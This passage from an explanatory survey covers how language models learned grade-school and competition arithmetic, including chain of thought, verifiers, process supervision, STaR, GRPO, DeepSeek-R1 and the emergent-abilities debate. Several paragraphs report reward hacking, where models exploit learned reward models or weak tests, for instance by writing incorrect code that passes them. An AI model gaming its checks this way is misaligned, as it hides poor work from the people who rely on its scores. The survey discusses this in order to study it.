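Their first theorem concerns models that answer immediately. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on how fast the model's width grows with the length of the expression, there is some length at which no transformer within those limits can evaluate every expression correctly. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, on the order of log *n* bits for expressions of length *n*.

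The proof depends on an assumption from complexity theory, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Both are classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them:

- **TC⁰** contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The circuits may grow wider, but only polynomially, and may include gates that take a majority vote of their inputs.
- **NC¹** contains problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

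A transformer that answers in one pass can compute only what a TC⁰ circuit can. Feng and colleagues showed that evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. If such a transformer could evaluate expressions of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Most researchers consider this very unlikely, but it had not been ruled out when the paper appeared.

Their next theorem shows that a transformer with five layers and a width that doesn't grow with the expression can evaluate it by writing out the steps. The model does one operation at a time and copies the rest, so that (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) becomes 8 × (9 − 2), then 8 × 7, then 56. This theorem needs no unproved assumption. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) extends the analysis to longer chains, and its experiments on four arithmetic tasks agree with the theory. Transformers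 succeeded on the three inherently serial tasks only when they wrote out the steps.

These theorems describe what a network of a given size could do in principle, not what training will teach it. They also don't rule out solving GSM8K in one pass, because they concern expressions that grow without limit, while GSM8K problems take at most eight steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that a related theorem would begin to apply to a real model with 7 billion parameters only when the prompt reached about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, but only experiments can show whether it matters for school problems.

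### Testing the explanation

He and colleagues trained small transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, where each new order depends on the last. The results matched what the explanation predicts. Models that wrote down the order after every rearrangement succeeded at every length tested, up to 128. Those that answered immediately succeeded on short series but failed on longer ones, and the ones with more layers could handle longer series.

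Word problems provide similar evidence. Kurtulush found that models answering GSM8K questions immediately did worse on questions that needed more dependent steps, while models that wrote out their steps did about equally well regardless of the number of steps. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly require knowledge rather than a series of calculations, writing out the steps added 0 to 4.6 percentage points.

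Another way to test whether models use their steps is to alter them. He and colleagues let open reasoning models write out their solutions to competition problems, then deleted the steps and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as deleting all the steps. The finished steps apparently contain the answer in a form the model can use regardless of sentence order.

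In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) planted a calculation error in partial solutions to GSM8K problems and had 13 models finish them. In one solution, 42 + 14 became 54, and GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. The error lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points for Ministral 3B, a very small model, but by only 7 for GPT-5.2. Some stronger models noticed the mistake and redid the calculation, so OpenAI's 2021 explanation that a model can't recover from a wrong step no longer holds for them.

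### Minerva: the methods combined

Researchers had developed written steps and voting largely on easy problems. In June 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google applied both to MATH, the much harder set of competition problems, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They also continued PaLM's training on text rich in mathematics and called the resulting model Minerva.

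Minerva's training data included 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and web pages, and the pages were cleaned in a way that kept the formulas intact. In the tests, the model was given four worked solutions before each MATH problem and had no calculator. An answer counted as correct if it was mathematically equivalent to the official one, even if the steps were wrong.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
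|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 4.4% | 33.0% |
| Minerva, 62 billion, one solution | 27.6% | 52.4% |
| Minerva, 62 billion, majority vote | 43.4% | 68.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 56.5% |
| Minerva, 540 billion, one solution | 33.6% | 58.8% |
| Minerva, 540 billion, majority vote | 50.3% | 78.5% |

The score of 50.3% on MATH was far above both the previous best published score, 6.9%, and what forecasters had expected for that date. For the largest model, training on mathematical text added about 25 percentage points, and voting over 64 solutions added another 17.

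The extra training nearly quadrupled the largest model's MATH score but raised its GSM8K score by only 2.3 points. Anyone using grade school problems to follow progress in mathematics would have missed most of the improvement. However, the 62-billion-parameter model, which trained on about four times as much of the new text as the largest model, gained 19 points on GSM8K.

### What the old scores had missed

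PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K without writing out the steps and 56.9% when prompted to write them out, with the same parameters. Researchers concluded that the earlier scores had understated what models could do. Kojima and colleagues described "untapped and understudied" abilities that a simple prompt could bring out.

This conclusion is right about the scores, but it can be taken too far. A person who can multiply 47 by 86 on paper may be unable to do it mentally, and succeeding on paper doesn't show a hidden talent for mental arithmetic. Similarly, a model can carry out longer calculations when it writes out its steps than when it answers immediately. GPT-3's low score on sums such as 6 + (4 × 8) was a fair measure of what it could do immediately after seeing solved examples, but a poor measure of what it could do when it wrote out its steps.

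Much of the rise in GSM8K scores between 2021 and 2022 came from better ways of using models rather than from better models, which complicates reading the scores as a record of progress. Most of that gain was also available only once. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought without being asked, so a prompt that requests them now adds much less.

### What models can do without written steps

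Measuring this ability has become harder because many models write out steps even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that only four of 20 published comparisons had prevented this. When they asked Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from China, for the final answer alone, it gave long answers to 76% of GSM8K questions, even with its reasoning mode off.

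The older results are probably less affected. Wei and colleagues' comparison used solved examples that showed only answers, and Ariel and colleagues found that such examples nearly eliminated unrequested steps.

To get a true immediate answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens. Kurtulush used a limit of 32 tokens. Their GSM8K results were as follows:

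| Model | Immediate answer | With written steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | Kurtulush |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | Kurtulush |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | Kurtulush |
| Median of 29 open models, up to 35 billion parameters | 25.9% | 91.9% | Ariel and colleagues |
| Qwen4-Max, on 100 questions | 90.2% | 96.3% | Ariel and colleagues |

The smaller models still need to write out the steps for most of the GSM8K problems they can solve. When they answer immediately, they typically score not far above the 17.9% that PaLM scored in 2022, although PaLM was many times larger. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that these models have more trouble calculating than setting up the expression.

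Qwen4-Max solved about nine in ten GSM8K problems without writing out any steps, which no model could do in 2022 even with steps and a vote among several answers. It may have memorized some of the answers, since the questions have been public since 2021. Writing out the steps still helped, especially on harder problems. It raised the model's score by 16 percentage points on a set of MATH questions, compared with 6 on GSM8K.

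## How do verifiers and checkable answers raise scores?

A majority vote fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, even if a few of its attempts are right. Finding those few requires a way to judge solutions. Cobbe and colleagues built a verifier to do this for GSM8K in 2021, the year before Wang and colleagues introduced the vote. The verifier is a second language model that estimates the probability that each proposed solution is correct. OpenAI argued that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. A system that makes 100 attempts also needs only one of them to be right, provided it can identify which one.

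### The 2021 verifier, step by step

Cobbe and colleagues started from models of the GPT-3 family and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, on the GSM8K training problems, going through the whole set twice.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, or about 750,000 in all.
3. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the official one.
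4. They trained the verifier on these solutions to predict the labels.
5. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions, the verifier scored them, and the system returned the one with the highest score.

The generator's training was stopped early because further passes through the problems made its solutions more alike, even though its single best guess kept improving. A verifier can only choose a correct solution if the generator has produced one, and the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts was right peaked within the first few passes.

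The 6-billion-parameter model had scored 20.6% with fine-tuning alone. With a verifier of the same size, it slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, so adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. OpenAI's 55% came from the 175-billion-parameter model with a verifier. By extending the trend for fine-tuning alone, Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that reaching 80% would take an absurdly large model. However, the computing needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so writing 100 solutions with the small model takes more than three times as much computing as writing one with the large model, before counting the verifier.

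The method also needs many training problems, and with too few, verifiers did no better than plain fine-tuning. The verifier is trained on 100 solutions to each problem, so it can learn to predict the labels by memorising the problems' answers, which doesn't help on new ones. Larger verifiers needed fewer training problems before they began to help.

The small model's accuracy rose until it was writing about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a long search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is wrong but gets a very high score. The chance of finding at least one is about 10% in 100 attempts and 96% in 3,200, and a system that always returns the highest-scoring solution will return it. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions reduces this risk. Voting worked best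 with the top three to five solutions out of 100, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues to judge reasoning. A verifier that scored the solution after every token, instead of only at the end, learned more slowly but eventually did better. They thought that judging the solution as it unfolded kept the verifier from simply memorising answers.

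In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) found that the verifier's size could matter more than the generator's. They had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million grade school math problems with Python solutions, and fine-tuned small models on them. Making the generator ten times larger raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while making the verifier ten times larger raised it by 7.2. On GSM8K, their 1.3-billion-parameter generator scored 68.2% without a verifier and 81.5% with one of the same size, compared with 77.4% for GPT-3.5. The generator found a right answer to 94% of the problems within 32 attempts, so most of the remaining errors came from the verifier choosing a wrong answer when a right one was available.

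### The built-in calculator

Cobbe and colleagues' models also had help with arithmetic. In the training solutions, each calculation appears a second time between double angle brackets, as in <<12*8=96>>. A program and a fine-tuned model, not the problem writers, added these notes afterwards, and the generator learned to write them like any other text.

During testing, whenever the model wrote an expression and an equals sign inside the brackets, a short program computed the result and inserted it in place of what the model would have written next. If the program could not evaluate the expression, the model generated the next text as usual.

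The calculator prevents errors such as 8 × 12 = 86, but only if the model enters the right calculation. The fine-tuned GPT-3 gave *x* the wrong value in the problem about Jeff and Brad. It had put only "25" between the brackets, so the calculator returned 25. The verifier picked a solution that correctly divided 100 by 5.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Labelling solutions by their final answers takes little work, but it marks some solutions with faulty reasoning as correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example chosen for its bad reasoning. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model calculated six masks a day, then multiplied by 2 to get 12, with the explanation that "there are 2 days in a day".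 The answer is right, but the nonsensical explanation would mislead a pupil, and a verifier trained on it learns to accept such steps.

Process supervision trains a model with feedback on each step of a solution, rather than only on the final answer as in outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted imitation of the human-written solutions as process supervision because the model learns from every step. They also asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, and trained a verifier on these marks.

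Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the solution.

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
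| From its own solutions with right answers | Verifier trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human-written solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human-written solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The type of supervision hardly affected the accuracy of final answers, and the outcome method needed only an answer of a few tokens for each problem instead of a full written solution. The type of supervision made more difference to mistakes in the steps, but the size of that difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did.

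The verifier trained on final answers greatly reduced trace errors, although it was never trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer in order to check it. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

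### Step labels on harder problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI on the competition problems in MATH. Its authors included Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who had led the work on GSM8K. The team used models built from GPT-4 and far more human labour, collecting about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Workers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake.

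One verifier predicts the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution, so one doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score. For example, if five steps get 0.98 each and a sixth gets 0.2, the solution scores about 0.18.

With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem, Lightman and colleagues got these results on 500 MATH problems:

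| How the system chose a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Verifier trained on steps | 78.2% |

The advantage of the verifier trained on steps grew with the number of solutions. This suggests that the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 attempts came from a weak verifier rather than a fixed limit on search. On physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams published after the model's training text was collected, the verifier trained on steps scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers.

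The two verifiers in the main experiment were trained on different solutions, so the difference in their scores may not come only from their labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using their large step verifier in place of human labellers. The small verifiers trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, since step labels show where a solution went wrong. Those trained on one label per solution did noticeably better when the label came from the large verifier than when it came from checking the final answer, presumably because the large verifier rejected solutions that were right by luck.

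Lightman and colleagues argue that Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final answers because they had too few step labels (fewer than 10,000). In Lightman and colleagues' own results, a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better as the number of step labels grows. This explanation fits both sets of results, although the problems and the models also differed. Someone who looked only at final answers on GSM8K in 2022 would have concluded that step labels weren't worth paying for, but a year later they gave the best results on competition problems.

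Researchers soon looked for ways to avoid labelling steps by hand. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd (2023), which has a model continue from a given step many times and judges the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. People no longer need to read the steps, but the labels are again only as good as the final-answer check. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also reports a 2024 finding that existing step verifiers typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

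### Training a model on its own solutions

A verifier helps to choose among solutions but leaves the generator as it was. The same check of final answers can also improve the generator. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", used a simple loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it solve every training problem in steps.
2. Keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
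3. Fine-tune the original model on them.
4. Use the new model to solve the problems again, and repeat.

In this loop, the model learns nothing from problems it can't solve. For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for steps leading to it. If the steps reached the answer, the researchers added the solution to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

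They tested the method on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. At first, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, even when it wrote out the carries. One round with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers directly. Without hints, the model generally made little progress on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

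The GSM8K results were much weaker. GPT-J scored 3.1% with worked examples in the prompt, 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 10.7% with STaR. The hints made little difference. The low score was largely due to the starting model. When Uesato and colleagues applied nearly the same loop to their 70-billion-parameter model, its majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.5% to 76.5%.

Lucky answers can do more harm in this loop than in a verifier, because the model learns the bad steps behind them and then produces the next round's training data. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled with more randomness to collect more correct answers, the written sums gradually became meaningless and progress stopped. The model also has to get some answers right at the start, and GPT-2 was too weak to start improving this way even on addition.

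STaR is close to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives rewards and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded behaviour more probable. Let *r* be 1 if a solution reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A basic reinforcement-learning update changes the parameters in proportion to

*r* × ∇ log *p*(solution | problem),

where ∇ log *p* is the direction that makes this solution more probable. A wrong solution has *r* = 0 and changes nothing, which amounts to throwing it away, as STaR does.

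### Learning from a group of attempts

Throwing away the wrong solutions wastes information, since a model could learn to avoid them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses both right and wrong solutions. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

Take Beth's cookies, where the correct answer is 6, and suppose the model makes five attempts. The reward here follows the rule in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the same company. The model gets one point for a correct final answer and, in this simplified version, one point for keeping its reasoning inside the required markers:

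total reward = accuracy reward + format reward.

| Attempt | Final answer | Accuracy | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| Stops at the total | 96 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Takes 8 × 12 to be 86 | 5.375 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Counts one batch instead of four | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Treats 8 dozen as 8 cookies | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

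The advantage measures how much better an attempt did than the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards).

The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct attempt gets (2 − 1.2) ÷ 0.4 = +2, and each wrong one gets (1 − 1.2) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. All five attempts earned the point for following the format, so it doesn't affect these results.

The update then makes the first solution more probable and the others less so. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt *i* under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Training tries to increase the average over the group of

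min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*ᵢ),

minus a small penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between two limits. If ε is 0.2, the correct solution's term rises from 2 to 2.4 as it becomes 20% more probable, after which there is nothing more to gain in that update. A wrong solution's term rises from −0.5 to −0.4 as it becomes 20% less probable, and then stops too. These limits prevent one lucky group from changing the model too much.

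The model learns only from problems it solves some of the time, because if all five attempts are right, or all five are wrong, their rewards are equal. The +2 applies to every token of the first solution, which would have earned the same reward if it had reached 6 through nonsensical reasoning, as in the problem about the masks.

The first GRPO model had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 attempts at each. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. A trained reward model, much like a verifier, scored the attempts. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer, reported gains on GSM8K, and gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

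### From school problems to o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says little about how the rewards worked, but it gives scores on AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. This ranking method is much the same as the one Cobbe and colleagues used with their verifier, but the model generating the answers is far stronger.

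DeepSeek published its training method a few months later. It used GRPO to train a pretrained model, without worked solutions, on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, or more than 5 million solutions over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote.

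Nobody told DeepSeek-R1-Zero how to reason, but during training its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its steps and try other approaches. OpenAI also reported that o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes. OpenAI had built the verifier in 2021 because a model couldn't recover from a wrong step. Through reinforcement learning, the model that writes the solution learned to do some of the verifier's checking itself.

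DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems, whether they judged answers or steps, because it had seen reward hacking in long training runs, where the model finds ways to get high scores without doing the task well. This seems to contradict Uesato and colleagues, who got lower error rates by training against a verifier than by training against final answers. The results probably differ because Uesato and colleagues ran only five rounds of training, while DeepSeek ran thousands of updates. A search through more than 400 solutions turned up wrong ones that the 2021 verifier scored highly, and a long training run similarly gives the model many more chances to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. A rule that compares two numbers has far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

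However, the rule doesn't improve the quality of the steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To produce the final DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples and later added a reward for sticking to one language. That reward slightly lowered the model's scores. Partway through, DeepSeek also sampled many solutions, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on them, much as STaR does.

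Most of these methods had an early trial on school problems:

| Method | Early results on school arithmetic | Later result on harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained on final answers | GSM8K, 2021 | 72.4% on MATH, 2023 |
| Verifier trained on steps | GSM8K, 2022 | 78.2% on MATH, 2023 |
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | Addition and GSM8K, 2022 | One stage of DeepSeek-R1, 2025 |
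| GRPO | GSM8K, together with MATH, 2024 | 77.9% on AIME, 2025 |

These methods also drew on work outside school arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues took their loop from expert iteration, a reinforcement-learning technique in which a program learns by playing against itself, and other researchers had already used a similar loop for formal proofs. Still, researchers could test whether a method worked on GSM8K with few resources, one to three years before it produced large gains on harder problems.

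The trained models transferred to other math problems much less well than the methods did. Uesato and colleagues tested their GSM8K models on the pre-algebra questions from MATH, leaving out those with diagrams. Every model got 60% to 70% wrong, regardless of the type of supervision it had received. By the time o1 appeared, OpenAI considered both GSM8K and MATH too easy to distinguish between the best models.

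### Checking more than a final number

Developers now use checkable rewards well beyond arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal proofs, database questions, games and code that has to pass tests. It notes that a model can still exploit a weak check, for example by writing incorrect code that passes the tests.

Researchers now use GSM8K for small experiments. *PreFT* (2026) uses it to test a fine-tuning method meant to make the finished model more efficient to run, with GRPO and four attempts per question. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) revisits Uesato and colleagues' question with a model of only half a billion parameters, comparing rewards for the answer, for the steps and for both.

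Researchers still disagree about what this training adds. A later revision of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and colleagues (2026) that the training works less by teaching new knowledge than by activating abilities the model already has. The formula for the advantage makes this plausible, since a model can be rewarded only for solutions it sometimes finds. But a model can still improve beyond its starting level by building on what it has just learned, as GPT-J did when learning sums of one length helped it learn the next.

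A proof has no final number to compare with an official answer, so the original check doesn't work for most research mathematics. A computer can, however, check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *LeanPRM* used Lean to label steps, then used those labels to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, as learned judges of answers can, and proposes programs that check the form of each step directly. Such programs are hard to fool, but they can check only what someone has managed to state as a rule.

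## Did arithmetic ability appear suddenly as models grew?

GPT-3's jump from 8.4% to 80.4% on three-digit addition became a standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. Scores stay close to random guessing up to some model size, then climb well above that level. The definition goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and to the idea that changes in quantity can lead to changes in kind.

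Several of their examples involve arithmetic. The table gives the smallest model that showed each ability and the number of operations its training took.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, few-shot | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, few-shot | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
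| Word problems, gain from chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Eight-digit addition, gain from a scratchpad after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

"Showing" an ability was a low bar, since GPT-3 still got most of these sums wrong at the sizes listed.

The model in the last row succeeded with less than a 4,000th of the largest GPT-3's parameters because it had trained on sums and wrote out its steps. Wei and colleagues pointed to 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing while two much larger models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, did not, so they didn't claim that an ability needs a fixed model size. PaLM may have done better because of better training text, and because it received numbers one digit at a time.

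### Why the jumps worried forecasters

Developers can predict a larger model's pretraining loss quite well. This is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) contrasts this with the abrupt changes in performance on single tasks. The paper compares the two to the climate and the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. A company could therefore be fairly confident that a bigger model would be better overall, and invest in it, without knowing what it would be able to do.

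Someone who had only the GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters would have seen scores below 1% on three-digit addition and had little reason to expect that a larger one would reach 80%. A sudden gain in addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues worried that a dangerous ability could appear in the same way, after tests on smaller models had found nothing. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) listed arithmetic among the abilities that improve abruptly and concluded that it was largely impossible to predict when a specific skill would appear.

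People also misjudged why some scores stayed flat. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be at fault. PaLM later beat chance on that test without the design change they had proposed.

Some people saw no jump in the arithmetic scores. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a forum post from soon after GPT-3's release, examined the results for all eight model sizes and described the arithmetic trend as exponential. A commenter on the post argued that the scores contained no step and that OpenAI's graph only made there appear to be one.

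### How exact match turns a slope into a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford later turned this suspicion into a testable theory. Their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose an answer has *L* digits, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. As with the steps of a word problem, these chances multiply. Exact match requires all *L* digits to be right, so

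exact-match score = *p*ᴸ.

The average number of wrong digits is *L*(1 − *p*), which changes at a constant rate as *p* rises. For a five-digit answer, the two measures look very different:

| Chance that each digit is right (*p*) | Exact match (*p*⁵) | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

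Raising per-digit accuracy *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 1.5 wrong digits on average from a five-digit answer but barely changes the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong digit and nearly triples the score. The slope of the exact-match curve is *Lp*ᴸ⁻¹, where *L* is the number of digits in the answer, so one extra percentage point of digit accuracy adds about 0.04 points to the score when *p* is 0.3 and about 3.3 points when *p* is 0.9.

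Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to model size by assuming that the loss per token falls smoothly as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which rises smoothly as *N* grows. Raising *p* to the power *L* produces a curve that resembles the published jumps.

A small test makes the curve look even sharper. At *p* = 0.2, a model would get about one five-digit answer in 3,000 right, so it would often score zero on a test of 2,000 problems and appear to have no ability at all.

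### Scoring the same sums again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to make an answer correct. Exact match showed the familiar jump for longer answers, but by token edit distance the models improved steadily with size. When the team generated many more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*ᴸ predicts.

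The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the second largest, and the largest gains on GPT-3's arithmetic problems had come between those two sizes, so a smooth line through the four points can't rule out a sudden change between two of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also offer evidence that doesn't depend on arithmetic. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the model rates the correct option highest and none otherwise. They also produced an "emergent" ability on purpose, using small networks that were getting steadily better at reconstructing images. When they counted only reconstructions with error below a cutoff, the score jumped sharply.

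The formula explains much of the pattern in GPT-3's original scores. If we treat the answers to three-digit additions as having three digits, the scores of the three largest models (0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%) imply that they got about 21%, 44% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but a much less sudden one.

The choice of scoring rule doesn't explain why the largest model did so much worse on longer sums. With the same 93% accuracy per digit, it would have got about three quarters of four-digit additions right, but it got only a quarter. Its scores imply roughly 71% accuracy per digit on four-digit sums and 62% on five-digit ones, so each digit was harder to get right in a longer sum. The formula behind these estimates treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

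Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presented the paper as a reason to worry less about unpredictable abilities. But the paper states that models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

### Does partial credit measure the right thing?

A person who asks for a total needs every digit to be correct. If the correct answer is 5,789, then 5,788 and 1,789 each contain one wrong digit, but the first is off by one and the second by 4,000. Edit distance over digits gives both the same score, and neither would be acceptable on an invoice. A model that goes from 59% to 95% accuracy on five-digit answers has become much more useful, even if its accuracy per digit only rose from 90% to 99%.

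Digit accuracy, the smoother measure, is useful for forecasting because it improves earlier than exact match. Someone can use digit accuracy to anticipate progress and exact match to decide whether a model is ready. A low exact-match score is not evidence that nothing is improving.

Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the scoring question in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to correct answers rose with model size, while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require a long, exactly correct answer. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

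On at least one task, a jump in ability has to be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Models that must do several dependent calculations without writing them down face a similar limit. The retrieval result shows that new abilities can depend on size, but not that GPT-3's arithmetic did.

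The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump remains when researchers change the scoring, the prompt and the mix of easy and hard questions, and if they can find a new mechanism inside the larger model. The jump in GPT-3's addition scores shrinks a good deal when the scoring changes.

### A threshold in training loss

GSM8K scores also stay low for a long time before they rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They then used 12 sets of questions to test copies of the models saved during training.

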